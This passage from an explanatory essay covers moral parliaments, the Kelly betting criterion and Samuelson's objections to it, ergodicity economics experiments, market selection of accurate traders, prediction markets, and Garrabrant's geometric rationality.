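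In 2019, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that bargaining was worse than at least one form of expected choiceworthiness. In the version published in 2024, they thought that neither was clearly better.

### A parliament in the head

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, suggested in 2006 that people could handle moral doubt by imagining a parliament. Each moral theory gets delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it, and the delegates bargain and then vote. Bostrom developed the idea with Toby Ord, but *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* describes their 2009 proposal as under-specified. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) filled in some of the rules.

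Under ordinary majority voting, a theory with 51% of the delegates could ignore all the others. Newberry and Ord therefore have the delegates bargain believing that a lottery will decide, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. Suppose theory A has 60% of the delegates and theory B has 40%. Each theory's favorite option is worth 1 to it and 0 to the other, and a compromise is worth 0.7 to both. Without a deal, A's delegates expect 0.6 and B's expect 0.4. Both sides do better by voting for the compromise, even though A has a majority.

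The delegates expect the lottery when they vote, but the option with the most votes wins, so a view with very little support can't win by luck. Real politicians would soon notice the trick, but Newberry and Ord can stipulate that imaginary delegates don't. When no compromise is available, however, the largest bloc still gets its way. If A and B disagree about a series of yes-or-no questions and settle each one separately, B, the smaller bloc, loses every time.

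Newberry and Ord illustrate the parliament with Kira, who is choosing dinner. She has 40% credence in a theory that only human welfare matters, which favors the pork pie, and 30% in a theory that counts vertebrates but not clams, which favors the linguine with clams. She has 10% credence in a theory that counts all animals, which favors the lentil curry, and 20% in a rule against eating pork, which allows the linguine or the curry. If she followed her most likely theory, she would choose the pie. If she chose the dish most likely to be permissible, she would have the linguine, which has a 50% chance of being permissible. Newberry and Ord think her parliament would probably settle on the curry, because none of the delegates would object to it strongly. This is plausible, but it is a guess, since the example doesn't specify how strongly each theory favors one dish over another.

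They acknowledge several weaknesses. Three equally likely theories might rank three options in a circle, so that two thirds of the delegates prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Kira's choices could then cycle as the customer's choices of pizza toppings did. The parliament also faces Jenny's problem. If it meets separately for each decision, it can choose a series of actions that every theory considers worse than another series. Meeting only once would mean planning a whole lifetime of decisions. Political theorists also still disagree about how a real parliament should work, so there is no agreed design to copy.

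Delegates can also gain from the lottery by taking extreme opening positions. Suppose B's delegates find an option that is worth −2 to A and announce that they will vote for it unless A's delegates make concessions. Without a deal, A's delegates now expect 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2. They would accept a deal worth 0.3 to them, though before the announcement they would have refused anything below 0.6.

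Since the delegates are imaginary, Kira could forbid them to bluff. That wouldn't help if B sincerely considered the terrible option best, because its delegates could win the same concessions just by planning to vote honestly. Even a theory with 1% of the delegates could win concessions this way if its favorite option were bad enough by everyone else's standards.

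## Why bet to maximize the expected logarithm of wealth?

The parts of a composite agent can bet with each other, as Critch's two parties do, as well as trade votes like the imaginary delegates. Each part's later influence then depends on how much it stakes now. In 1956, John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, published the best-known rule for sizing bets. Like the Nash solution, it maximizes a product, but the product is of one gambler's results from successive bets rather than different people's gains.

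### A coin that lands heads 60% of the time

Suppose Alice can bet repeatedly on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, and a winning bet earns her as much as she staked. If she always stakes a fraction f of her wealth on heads, each head multiplies her wealth by 1 + f and each tail multiplies it by 1 − f. After N bets with W heads, her wealth has changed by a factor of

(1 + f)^W · (1 − f)^(N − W).

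The logarithm of this factor, divided by N, is her average log growth per bet. In a long series about 60% of the tosses are heads, so the average approaches

g(f) = 0.6 ln(1 + f) + 0.4 ln(1 − f).

This is largest when 0.6/(1 + f) = 0.4/(1 − f), which gives f = 0.2. Alice should stake 20% of her wealth each time, which gives an expected log growth of about 0.020, or 2% per bet. If the chance of heads is p, the best fraction to stake at even odds is 2p − 1. At other odds, it is the expected profit per dollar staked, divided by the profit per dollar if she wins.

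The table shows what happens to a starting wealth of 1 at different stakes.

| Stake | Log growth per bet | Median after 100 bets | Mean after 100 bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 0.015 | 4.5 | 7.2 |
| **20%** | 0.020 | 7.5 | 51 |
| **30%** | 0.015 | 4.4 | 339 |
| **40%** | −0.002 | 0.78 | 2,200 |
| **100%** | −∞ | 0 | 83 million |

The mean rises with the stake because of enormous but increasingly rare outcomes. If Alice stakes everything on each bet, her mean wealth after ten bets is 6.2 times what she started with, but she has only a 0.6% chance of having any money left. If she stakes more than about 39% of her wealth on each bet, her wealth shrinks toward zero in the long run, even though every bet is in her favor.

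### The long run

*A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (Kelly, 1956) is about communication. Its gambler receives the results of baseball games over a noisy wire while she can still bet on them. Her highest possible growth rate, with logarithms to base 2, equals the rate at which the wire transmits information. A wire that is right 60% of the time transmits 0.029 bits per game, which is the same as Alice's 0.020 measured with natural logarithms.

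Kelly also covered bets with several possible outcomes. If the bookmaker takes no cut, the gambler should spread all her wealth over the outcomes in proportion to her probabilities, whatever odds the bookmaker offers. Alice could put 60% of her money on heads and 40% on tails. She would then have 1.2 times her original wealth after heads and 0.8 times after tails. She would get the same results by staking 20% on heads and keeping the rest.

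Kelly proved that in a game that never ends, someone who bets this way will, with probability one, eventually get ahead of anyone who stakes a different fixed fraction, and stay ahead. He left open whether a gambler could do better by varying her stakes. The statistician Leo Breiman, in *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games* (1961), showed that she couldn't, in two senses:

- **Wealth.** If a strategy doesn't become close to Kelly's in the long run, the wealth it produces becomes a vanishing fraction of the Kelly bettor's.
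- **Time.** As the target gets larger, no other strategy has a shorter expected time to reach it.

Algoet and Cover later extended the result about growth to bets that need not be independent or alike.

### What the law of large numbers leaves out

Real bettors stop at some point. By the law of large numbers, the share of heads will probably be close to 60% after many tosses, but typical deviations from the expected number of heads get larger as the series gets longer. Replacing one tail with a head multiplies Alice's final wealth by 1.2/0.8, or 1.5. After 1,000 bets, a standard deviation is about 15 heads, and getting 15 more heads than expected would make her more than 400 times as rich as getting the expected number. Her wealth therefore becomes less predictable as she makes more bets, even though her average growth rate becomes more predictable.

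She may also have to wait a long time for the advantage to show. After 100 bets at the Kelly stake, there is an 18% chance that she has lost money. Someone who stakes 10% on the same tosses has about a 30% chance of being ahead of her after 100 bets, and a 6% chance after 1,000. *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* reports that the wait can be very long for risky ventures but is moderate when the risk is low.

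Kelly's rule isn't the best way to reach a fixed target in a fixed number of bets. If Alice has one toss left and needs to double her money, she has to stake all of it. Breiman worked out the best strategy for such cases, but thought Kelly's rule was a good approximation when there are many bets.

### Samuelson's objection

The economist Paul Samuelson argued for decades that none of this tells people how they ought to bet. In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), he describes offering a colleague a coin toss that would win the colleague $200 or lose him $100. The colleague refused because he would feel the loss more than the gain, but said he would accept 100 such bets, which would give him a better than 99% chance of coming out ahead.

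Samuelson thought this was a mistake. Suppose the colleague would refuse a single toss at any level of wealth he could reach during the series. Whatever happened in the first 99 tosses, he would then want to skip the last one, so he should prefer 99 tosses to 100. By the same argument, he should prefer 98 to 99, and so on down to none. The chance of a loss gets smaller as the series gets longer, but the possible loss grows to $10,000. The argument doesn't apply to someone who would accept a toss after a few early wins, or to someone who asks for 100 bets of $2 against $1, since that divides the original risk instead of adding to it.

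In a 1979 paper, *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big*, Samuelson granted that the Kelly bettor will "with odds that go to one as N soars, beat me". But a high chance of finishing ahead doesn't imply a higher expected utility, because expected utility also depends on how far ahead or behind each person finishes.

Suppose Alice's utility is linear in money, so an extra dollar is worth the same to her however rich she is. She should then stake everything on every toss, because that maximizes her mean wealth. Over ten bets, her mean is 6.2, compared with 1.5 at the Kelly stake. Over 100 bets, she ends up with nothing unless every toss lands heads, which has a probability of about 1 in 15 sextillion. But her mean is 83 million, compared with 51 at the Kelly stake, so she has even more reason not to follow Kelly when there are more bets.

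Samuelson's point also holds for utilities less extreme than linear utility. In *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences* (1971), he considered utilities proportional to a power of wealth. If Alice's utility is the square root of her wealth, her best stake is 38%. If it is −1/wealth, which makes her more cautious than a Kelly bettor, her best stake is 10%. These stakes are best for any number of bets, because a power of a product is the product of the powers. With independent bets and a constant stake, the expected value over N bets is therefore the expected value for one bet raised to the Nth power.

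*The Importance of Unlikely Events* (Eden, Larry Samuelson and Steiner, 2025) explains such a bettor's choices. Over a long horizon, almost all of her expected utility can come from series of flips with a very unlikely share of heads. With square-root utility, Alice bets exactly like a Kelly bettor who thinks the coin lands heads 69% of the time. With −1/wealth, she bets like one who thinks it lands heads 55% of the time. She knows the coin's true odds, but her utility function gives more weight to lucky series in the first case and to unlucky ones in the second.

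Samuelson pointed out in 1963 that choosing whatever will probably leave you better off can also make your preferences run in a circle, like those of the customer with the pizza slices. Suppose one gamble has a 51% chance of winning $1 and a 49% chance of losing $100, and an independent one has a 51% chance of losing $1 and a 49% chance of winning $100. The first will probably beat doing nothing, and doing nothing will probably beat the second. But the second will beat the first unless both of the likelier results occur, which has a 26% chance. Kelly's rule itself avoids this problem because it ranks stakes by a single number, their growth rate.

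Samuelson's mathematics is correct, and defenders of Kelly betting accept it, but it doesn't settle whether anyone should act on a 1-in-15-sextillion chance. Someone who finds acting on it absurd could conclude that her utility isn't linear, or that expected utility is a poor guide to chances that small.

### Does the rule depend on logarithmic utility?

Samuelson saw Kelly betting as just what expected-utility theory recommends to people with logarithmic utility. William Ziemba, a finance professor who promoted Kelly investing for decades, agrees that the rule maximizes expected utility only for them. But he still thinks it is valuable in practice for anyone who wants long-term growth (Ziemba 2016, *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*).

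Kelly believed that his rule had "nothing to do with the value function" a gambler attaches to money. The logarithm appears because gamblers reinvest their winnings, so their results multiply. He imagined a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest what he wins. This gambler's winnings add up instead of multiplying, so he should always put the dollar on the bet with the highest expected return. But Kelly also admitted that if a game stops after a fixed number of bets, the right stake depends on how the gambler values being broke compared with having a fortune. Every real game stops, so this concedes most of Samuelson's point. Garrabrant's defense of the rule doesn't need repeated bets, because it treats a bettor's possible futures as selves who deserve a fair share.

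The physicist Ole Peters goes further and argues that expected-utility theory starts from the wrong average. A quantity is ergodic if its average over all possible outcomes equals its average over time for a single individual. Suppose you gain 50% of your wealth if a coin lands heads and lose 40% if it lands tails. The average over outcomes is a gain of 5%. But one head and one tail multiply your wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so over time you lose about 5% per toss. Changes in wealth are therefore not ergodic, but changes in its logarithm are. In Peters's approach, called ergodicity economics, people should maximize growth over time, which means acting as if utility were logarithmic when gains multiply and linear when they add up.

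*The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (Peters and Adamou, 2018) claims that anyone who maximizes the expectation of a different utility function is certain to lose actual utility over time. This is true of Alice if she has linear utility and goes broke. Taken literally, it is false if her utility is −1/wealth, because she then stakes 10% and becomes steadily richer in the long run, though more slowly than a Kelly bettor.

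*'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience* (Toda, 2023) compares the two theories on the standard problem of how much to invest in a risky asset. The answers are identical if the investor has logarithmic utility. Otherwise, expected-utility theory divides the growth-maximizing share by a measure of the investor's risk aversion. Toda complains that ergodicity economics has no answer to slightly harder problems, such as how much to spend and save at each stage of life, and that it has produced few testable predictions. The first complaint seems fair, but the second less so, because ergodicity economics makes the precise prediction that the same person will take fewer risks when gains multiply than when they add up.

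### Staking less than the full amount

Many people who use Kelly's rule stake only a fraction of what it recommends. If Alice stakes 10% instead of 20%, she keeps 75% of her growth rate. In Ziemba's simulation, bettors started with 1,000 and made 700 bets, each with an expected profit of 14%. He ran it 1,000 times:

| | Full Kelly | Half Kelly |
|---|---|---|
| **Worst result** | 18 | 145 |
| **Median result** | 17,269 | 8,043 |
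| **Runs that ended above 1,000** | 870 | 954 |
| **Runs that ended above 100,000** | 166 | 1 |

Staking less also protects bettors against errors in their own probabilities. Suppose the coin lands heads only 55% of the time, but Alice believes 60%. Her growth rate is slightly below zero at a stake of 20%, but 0.005 at 10%. Doubling the right stake does more harm than halving it, because doubling eliminates her growth and halving reduces it by about a quarter.

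Uncertainty alone doesn't justify a smaller stake. If Alice thinks the coin is equally likely to be a 55% coin or a 65% coin, her growth rate for the next bet depends only on the average, so she should still stake 20%. The reason to stake less is that her estimate is probably too optimistic. People look for bets that seem favorable, and a bet often seems favorable because they have overestimated their chances. At even odds, staking half the Kelly amount is the same as averaging her 60% with the 50% that the odds imply, then staking the full Kelly amount. This average is a linear pool of her opinion and the bookmaker's, and using it makes sense to the extent that the bookmaker may know something she doesn't.

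### How people bet

Most people don't discover Kelly's rule for themselves. In *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Haghani and Dewey (2017) gave 61 participants $25 each to bet for half an hour on a simulated coin, after telling them it would land heads 60% of the time. Most were economics and finance students or young finance professionals. Participants could keep up to $250, but learned about this limit only when they got close to it.

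According to *Lessons from Betting on a Biased Coin* (2016), published by Haghani's investment firm, Elm Wealth, 28% of participants went bust and only 21% reached the maximum. Simulations suggest that 95% would have reached it by steadily staking 10% to 20% of their money. Eighteen participants bet everything on a single flip, 41 bet on tails at least once, and some raised their stakes after losing. The average stake of 15% was close to Kelly's 20%, but it combined bets that were much too small with bets that were much too large. The $250 limit makes Kelly's rule an imperfect standard here, since a player close to it has little reason to take risks.

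Meder, Rabe and colleagues (2019) tested Peters's prediction in a Copenhagen experiment, reported in *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*. They gave 18 people about $155 on each of two days. On one day, abstract images added or subtracted fixed amounts of money, and on the other they multiplied the participants' wealth. Once participants had learned what the images did, they made 312 choices a day between pairs of gambles. Ten of the resulting outcomes, picked at random, determined their payment.

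The researchers measured risk aversion on a scale where 0 corresponds to linear utility and 1 to logarithmic utility. Peters's theory predicts an increase of 1 from the additive day to the multiplicative day. The average increase was 1.001, with a 95% interval from 0.83 to 1.17, and every participant moved in the predicted direction. The theory fits less closely in the choices where linear and logarithmic utility recommend different gambles. People took the logarithmic option 72% of the time on the multiplicative day, but they also took it 49% of the time on the additive day, when linear utility favored the other option.

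Jason Doctor, Peter Wakker and Tong Wang objected in 2020 that the analysis didn't test expected-utility theory properly. According to *The influence of ergodicity on risk affinity of timed and non-timed respondents* (Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues, 2022), the three complained that the researchers applied a fixed utility function to each gamble separately. Someone who cares about her final wealth should instead plan the whole series by reasoning backward from the end, and the same utility function might then lead to different choices on the two days.

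Without fitting a utility function, Vanhoyweghen and colleagues asked 81 people to make 80 choices between a safer and a riskier bet with the same expected value, and showed some of them a running clock. The clock made no difference when gains added up, but when gains multiplied, people who saw it chose the safer bet, which maximizes growth, more often (p = 0.00007). The researchers take this as a sign that people's intuitions favor growth. But only the six people who finished richest won prizes, which gave everyone a reason to take the riskier bet, and people who stopped to think may have noticed that incentive more often.

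A larger replication, *Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk* (Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues, 2026), appeared in July 2026. The team, which includes Peters, fixed its design and analysis in advance. It paid participants in proportion to their final wealth and showed them their wealth after every gamble, which answers complaints that people in the first experiment couldn't tell how they were doing. The team planned to stop once the data favored one theory over the other by a factor of ten. It reached that point with 58 participants, and the data favored Peters's theory. This procedure wrongly supported his theory in 1.6% of simulations with no real effect.

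This makes it much more likely that people become more cautious when gains multiply. It doesn't fully answer Doctor, Wakker and Wang, because the rival theory in the new study was again a single utility function that stays the same across both sessions. Skjold and colleagues call this a specific interpretation of expected-utility theory. A better test would compare Peters's theory with one in which people plan for their final payment. Neither outcome would show that someone who values every dollar equally should follow the Kelly criterion.

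## Do the most accurate bettors end up with the money?

A gambler who follows Kelly's rule takes the odds as given, but when Kelly bettors bet against each other, their stakes set the odds. Each result then moves money toward the bettors who thought it more likely.

Suppose Alice and Bob have $100 each. Alice thinks a coin has a 60% chance of landing heads, and Bob thinks 10%. A Kelly bettor can spread all her money over the outcomes in proportion to her probabilities, so Alice puts $60 on heads and $40 on tails, while Bob puts $10 on heads and $90 on tails. The winning side shares the whole $200. A claim to $1 if the coin lands heads costs 35 cents, because $70 of the $200 is on heads. This price is the average of their probabilities for heads. If Bob had three times as much money as Alice, his opinion would count three times as much, and the price would be 22.5 cents.

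In general, if trader i has a share wᵢ of the total wealth and gives an outcome the probability pᵢ, then

- **Price of the outcome:** Σⱼ wⱼpⱼ
- **Trader i's share if it happens:** wᵢpᵢ / Σⱼ wⱼpⱼ

The second formula is Bayes' rule, with a trader's share of the wealth in place of the prior probability that she is right. After heads, Alice has $171 and Bob has $29. The ratio is 6 to 1 because Alice gave heads six times the probability that Bob did. The price of heads on the next toss rises to 53 cents, though neither trader has changed their mind. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock prove both formulas in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (2012). The weights in Critch's machine follow the same rule, but in the market nobody has to design it, because it results from the traders' own bets.

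### Three bettors

Garrabrant's version of this example adds a third bettor, here called Carol. She has $200 and thinks Alice and Bob are equally likely to be right, so she gives heads a probability of 35%. This time an outsider offers all three even odds on either side.

| | Starting money | Probability of heads | Bet | Money after heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice** | $100 | 60% | $20 on heads | $120 |
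| **Bob** | $100 | 10% | $80 on tails | $20 |
| **Carol** | $200 | 35% | $60 on tails | $140 |

Alice's and Bob's bets add up to $60 on tails, which is what Carol bets. The bets also match on the next toss. Carol has seen heads, so she now trusts Alice over Bob by 6 to 1. She gives heads a 53% chance and bets $8 on it. Alice bets $24 on heads and Bob bets $16 on tails, for a net bet of $8 on heads.

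The outsider therefore can't tell whether he is dealing with Carol or with Alice and Bob together. For betting, it doesn't matter where we draw the boundary of an agent. We could treat Carol as two bettors, or Alice and Bob as one agent who is unsure which theory of the coin to trust. Wentworth called the distribution of wealth in a market a hidden state, and among Kelly bettors that state works as a belief.

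Bettors who stake everything on the more likely side don't combine in this way. Alice's $100 on heads and Bob's $100 on tails would cancel out, but Carol would put $200 on tails. Garrabrant compares this to majority rule, which gives people a reason to fight over who belongs to which voting bloc. Kelly betting is more like proportional representation.

The match depends on fair odds. If the outsider pays only 95 cents for each dollar staked, Alice and Bob bet a net $62 on tails and Carol bets $56. Alice and Bob are then paying the outsider to let them bet against each other, and could match Carol by betting between themselves first. The match also applies only to bets. If Alice spends her winnings on apples and Bob spends his on oranges, the pair's purchases will change with every toss.

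### How accurate is the price?

Each bet multiplies a trader's share of the wealth by the probability she gave to the result, divided by the result's price. Her share can never exceed 1, so under the logarithmic penalty used earlier for pooled forecasts, the total penalty for the prices exceeds hers by at most ln(1/w), where w is her starting share. With a hundred equally rich traders, the prices' total penalty is therefore at most 4.6 more than the best trader's. This limit holds for any number of bets, even if an adversary chooses the results.

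Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated a hundred Kelly bettors who started with equal wealth and held fixed, randomly chosen opinions about an event whose true probability was 50%. After the event happened in 10 of the first 15 rounds, the richest bettors were those who put its probability at about two thirds. The distribution of wealth across opinions matched the beliefs of a single Bayesian who had started with no idea of the odds and seen the same rounds. Over 150 rounds, the market price stayed very close to the observed frequency, even though no bettor's opinion changed.

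When the bettors staked only a fifth of the Kelly amount, wealth stayed more evenly spread and the price kept fluctuating. The price behaved as if results from 17 rounds earlier counted half as much as new ones. Discounting older results wastes information if the odds are fixed, but it could be useful if they change.

If traders' willingness to risk a given number of dollars doesn't depend on their wealth, winning doesn't increase their influence. In a market of such traders, the price is a weighted geometric average of their beliefs, as in logarithmic pooling.

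### The market selection hypothesis

In 1953, the economist Milton Friedman argued that firms that don't maximize profits lose resources to those that do. In 1964, Paul Cootner applied this idea to forecasters, saying the better ones would accumulate wealth and move prices closer to the truth. The economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley named this the market selection hypothesis and tested it mathematically.

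Their first results, from 1992, favored Kelly bettors more than accurate ones. If all traders save at the same rate, those who maximize expected log wealth eventually own everything. If nobody does so, the most accurate forecaster may lose to someone who bets better on worse beliefs. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, let traders choose how much to save and found that the accurate ones then prosper, provided everyone is equally patient. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?*, extended this to every Pareto optimal allocation in a large class of economies. Accurate beliefs decide who survives, whatever the traders' attitudes to risk, under three conditions:

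- **Complete markets.** Traders can bet on every event that matters.
- **Bounded total wealth.** The total amount available to consume neither grows without limit nor shrinks to nothing.
- **Equal patience.** Everyone discounts the future at the same rate.

Attitudes to risk don't matter here, where traders also choose how much to save, although a cautious bettor falls behind a Kelly bettor when both reinvest everything. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, explain the result using marginal utility, the value to a trader of a little more consumption. If an allocation is Pareto optimal, no further trade can benefit both Alice and Bob. So if we multiply each trader's marginal utility after a series of events by the probability that trader gave to the series, the ratio of Alice's result to Bob's must be the same for every series.

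Suppose the coin lands heads 60% of the time, as Alice believes, and Bob now thinks it is fair. If 1,000 tosses produce 600 heads, Alice gave that sequence more than 500 million times the probability Bob did. Bob's marginal utility, relative to Alice's, must then be more than 500 million times what it was at the start. Alice's marginal utility can't fall to zero, because she can't consume more than there is, so Bob's must be very high, which means he is consuming almost nothing. The shape of his utility function affects how quickly this happens, but not whether it does. If two traders both have the right probabilities, the ratio of their marginal utilities stays the same, so a cautious trader can survive alongside a bold one.

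### When the wrong trader survives

Patience can make up for bad beliefs. Blume and Easley give each trader a survival index,

ln β − D(P‖Pᵢ),

where β is the value she places on consumption one period from now relative to consumption today, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of her beliefs from the truth. Anyone whose index is below the highest eventually vanishes. If Alice is right about the coin but has a β of 0.95, her index is −0.051. Bob's belief that the coin is fair costs him 0.020, but with a β of 0.98 his index is −0.040. He ends up with everything, and the price of heads settles at 50 cents instead of 60. If total wealth grows without limit, the shape of the utility functions matters too.

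Accurate traders can also lose if they can't bet on what they know. In one of Blume and Easley's examples, two traders can save only by buying a single asset that doubles their money each period. One trader knows this, but the other thinks the asset triples his money, so he saves more. The accurate trader's wealth falls by a third relative to the optimist's every period, so if they are equally rich at some point, she has less than 2% of their combined wealth ten periods later. In a version of the example with complete markets, the optimist's share of the wealth shrinks toward zero instead.

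Economists led by Bradford De Long argued in 1991 that noise traders, who trade on worthless information, could survive as a group even if each would probably fail. Such traders underestimate risk, so they take more of it and earn higher average returns, and a lucky few might get rich enough to maintain the group's share of the wealth. Blume and Easley reply that this works only with infinitely many traders. Gamblers who stake everything on each toss of a 60% coin also earn a higher average return than Kelly bettors. But if a million of them each bet on a separate coin, only about one would have any money left after 27 tosses, and soon none would.

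*Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (2026) proposes another way for less rational traders to persist, depending on trading frictions and how more and less rational traders affect each other. It uses a standard equation from evolutionary game theory in which successful types spread. Blume and Easley had already complained that economists often use this equation out of habit, without showing that it describes how traders learn or gain wealth.

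Even where selection works, it can't make prices more accurate in the long run than the best trader's beliefs. Suppose the coin is fair, Alice says 60% and Bob says 40%. Each head multiplies Alice's wealth relative to Bob's by 1.5, and each tail divides it by 1.5. When heads are ten ahead, she has 58 times as much as Bob and the price is close to 60 cents. When tails are ten ahead, the price is close to 40 cents. Blume and Easley (2006) show in *The Market Organism* that in such cases the price swings back and forth forever, even though the simple average of the two beliefs, 50%, is correct.

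If Bob said 42% instead, he would be closer to the truth than Alice and would eventually take all her money. The price would then settle at 42 cents, while the average of their opinions is 51%. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* points out that when a market selects the most accurate trader in this way, it loses the benefit of balancing opposite errors. The paper's remedy is to let some traders consider the market's consensus when they form their beliefs.

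### Is survival a test of rationality?

An impatient trader can vanish without making a mistake. Alice, with her β of 0.95, gave up consumption in the distant future for more early on, which is what she wanted. Nobody exploited her, and by her own standards she would have been worse off copying Bob, so vanishing is different from falling for a money pump. Blume and Easley's 1992 results include rational traders who lose everything to people following rules that no rational trader would choose.

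Learning well doesn't guarantee survival either. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) compares traders by their regret, which is the growth in log wealth they missed by not using the best fixed division of their money from the start. The difference between two traders' regrets exactly determines how their relative wealth changes. A Bayesian who begins with a finite list of theories, one of them true, has an expected regret that never exceeds a fixed limit. She drives out anyone whose regret grows without limit, however slowly, including learners that computer scientists consider excellent.

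But if every theory on her list is slightly wrong, she settles on the one nearest the truth, and her regret grows steadily. In one simulation, an event had a 70% chance of happening, and the Bayesian considered only 30%, 80% and 90%. Her rival used a trial-and-error method whose options included 70%. The Bayesian held half the wealth for about half of the first 10,000 rounds, but over the second half of a million rounds, the rival had nearly all of it. Small random errors in updating also ruin a bettor in the long run, even if they average out to zero.

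A Bayesian can also fail when the odds change, because by then she has almost ruled out the theory that has just become true. Easley and colleagues suggest adding a small, shrinking amount to the weight of every theory after each update. In a market, the equivalent would be a small transfer to every trader, so that someone who has long been wrong isn't too poor to influence the market when she becomes right. Survival shows that a trader's beliefs and saving suited past conditions better than those of the rivals she faced.

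### Skill and money in prediction markets

Prediction markets let people bet real money on events such as elections. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) analyzes betting on Kalshi, a regulated US exchange, in the month before the 2024 election. Traders who made more than 5,000 trades accounted for 79% of the volume and had the highest returns. Those who traded only once had the lowest returns, having put 73% of their money on Kamala Harris, who lost. Among people who traded more than 100 times, the politics of their home area didn't predict which way they bet.

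Prices on Kalshi and three other markets without tight betting limits had Brier scores of 0.166 to 0.185 for the presidential race, better than poll-based models, which scored 0.241 to 0.252. PredictIt, which let each trader invest no more than $850 in a contract, scored 0.219. This is consistent with well-informed traders needing large stakes to correct a price. In 24 House races where people had bet less than $250,000 in total, a poll-based model scored 0.192, better than Kalshi's 0.241.

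These figures fit the idea that prices depend more on money than on headcount, but they are weak evidence of selection. Kalshi's election markets had been open for only a month, so the biggest traders had probably brought most of their money with them. And in a single election, anyone who backed Donald Trump looks skilled. Blume and Easley suspect that traders learning from prices contributes at least as much to the accuracy of election markets as selection does.

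Studies of Polymarket, a larger exchange that runs on cryptocurrency, give more reason for doubt. Money there is highly concentrated, but *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets* (2026) warns that large stakes don't imply better information. *Whether Is Not When* (2026) looked for accounts whose profits were too consistent to be luck. It estimated that between 1.4% and 3.8% of the accounts it tested were skilled at predicting when events would happen, and that almost no accounts were skilled at predicting whether they would. Of the accounts that looked skilled at timing in the earlier half of the data, 22.5% also looked skilled in the later half, compared with 9% of the other accounts.

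Less accurate bettors haven't disappeared. *Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026), which covers trading since 2022, finds that unlikely outcomes are still overpriced, as they are at racetracks. The selection theorems assume a fixed group of traders, but people who lose on a betting site can top up their accounts from their wages, and new bettors keep arriving.

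## Is it rational to maximize a geometric mean of utilities?

Garrabrant counts Nash bargaining and Kelly betting as examples of geometric rationality because both maximize a geometric expectation, which is a geometric mean weighted by probability. He thinks an agent can reasonably choose this way even when it violates the VNM axioms.

To argue for this he uses a definition that he doesn't consider good enough for general use. The agent has several utility functions with values between 0 and 1, and each has a weight. The weights add up to one. To score a lottery L, the agent works out its expected utility under each function, raises each result to the power of that function's weight, and multiplies:

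score(L) = Πᵢ (E_L[uᵢ])^wᵢ

The agent prefers whichever lottery has the higher score. If there is only one utility function, its weight is 1 and the score is expected utility, so expected-utility maximizers are a special case.

The geometric mean here runs over utility functions, not over outcomes. An agent that took the geometric mean of a single utility function u over outcomes would choose like someone who maximizes the expected value of ln u. Kelly bettors satisfy independence for this reason. In the debate under *Should we maximize the geometric expectation of utility* (2024), one reader imagines writing down how good various outcomes are so that a robot can act for him. The numbers he wrote would depend on how the robot averages them, so he would ask that first. Garrabrant's agent can violate independence, and no choice of numbers for the outcomes will fix that.

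### Bargaining with possible selves

Garrabrant's argument for Kelly betting applies even to a single bet. Suppose a woman has $100 and can bet at even odds on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. She closes her eyes while someone tosses it. When she opens them, she will see either heads or tails, and her bet affects both of these possible selves. If she values every dollar equally, she should bet everything on heads, which leaves her tails-self with nothing. Garrabrant suggests that her heads-self rightfully owns $60 and her tails-self $40, and that each bets her own money on the world she lives in. The two bets partly cancel, leaving the $20 bet on heads that Kelly's rule recommends.

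Now suppose a winning bet earns only 95 cents per dollar. Betting on both sides is then wasteful, and the selves can do better by agreeing on a single bet b. Garrabrant has them use the Nash solution, with their probabilities as bargaining power and no money at all as the disagreement point. They maximize

(100 + 0.95b)^0.6 · (100 − b)^0.4,

which gives a bet of $17.89. This is again the Kelly bet.

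| | Money after heads | Money after tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Separate bets of $60 and $40** | $117.00 | $78.00 |
| **One bet of $17.89 on heads** | $117.00 | $82.11 |
| **One bet of $20.36 on heads** | $119.34 | $79.64 |

The tails-self gets the whole saving, which is a little odd because the argument began by giving each self her own money to bet. If a self who walked out of the talks could still place her separate bet, the disagreement point would be $117 and $78. The Nash solution would then be the last row, where they share the saving and bet more than Kelly recommends. So the argument leads to Kelly's rule only if a self who walks out loses all the money that is supposedly hers.

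Bargaining between possible selves also makes cautious people more cautious. Suppose the woman's utility is log(wealth + 1), with wealth in dollars. At even odds, she would bet about $20 without bargaining, but about $17 if her possible selves bargained over that utility. Garrabrant notices this problem and isn't sure he endorses going so far. Someone who values every dollar equally, as in Samuelson's objection, can deny that her possible selves own anything.

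Thompson sampling can also be seen as maximizing a geometric mean. Qu, Namkoong and Zeevi (2025), in *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling*, describe it as one of the most widely used methods for choosing repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs. It picks each option with a probability equal to the chance that the option is best. A doctor who is 70% sure that drug A is better than drug B would give the next patient A with 70% probability, and update as results come in. Garrabrant's *Geometric Exploration, Arithmetic Exploitation* (2022) treats the hypotheses as voters who each want their own favorite option. If q is the chance of giving A, the geometric mean of the voters' chances of getting their favorite, weighted by the probability of each hypothesis, is q^0.7 · (1 − q)^0.3, which is highest at q = 0.7.

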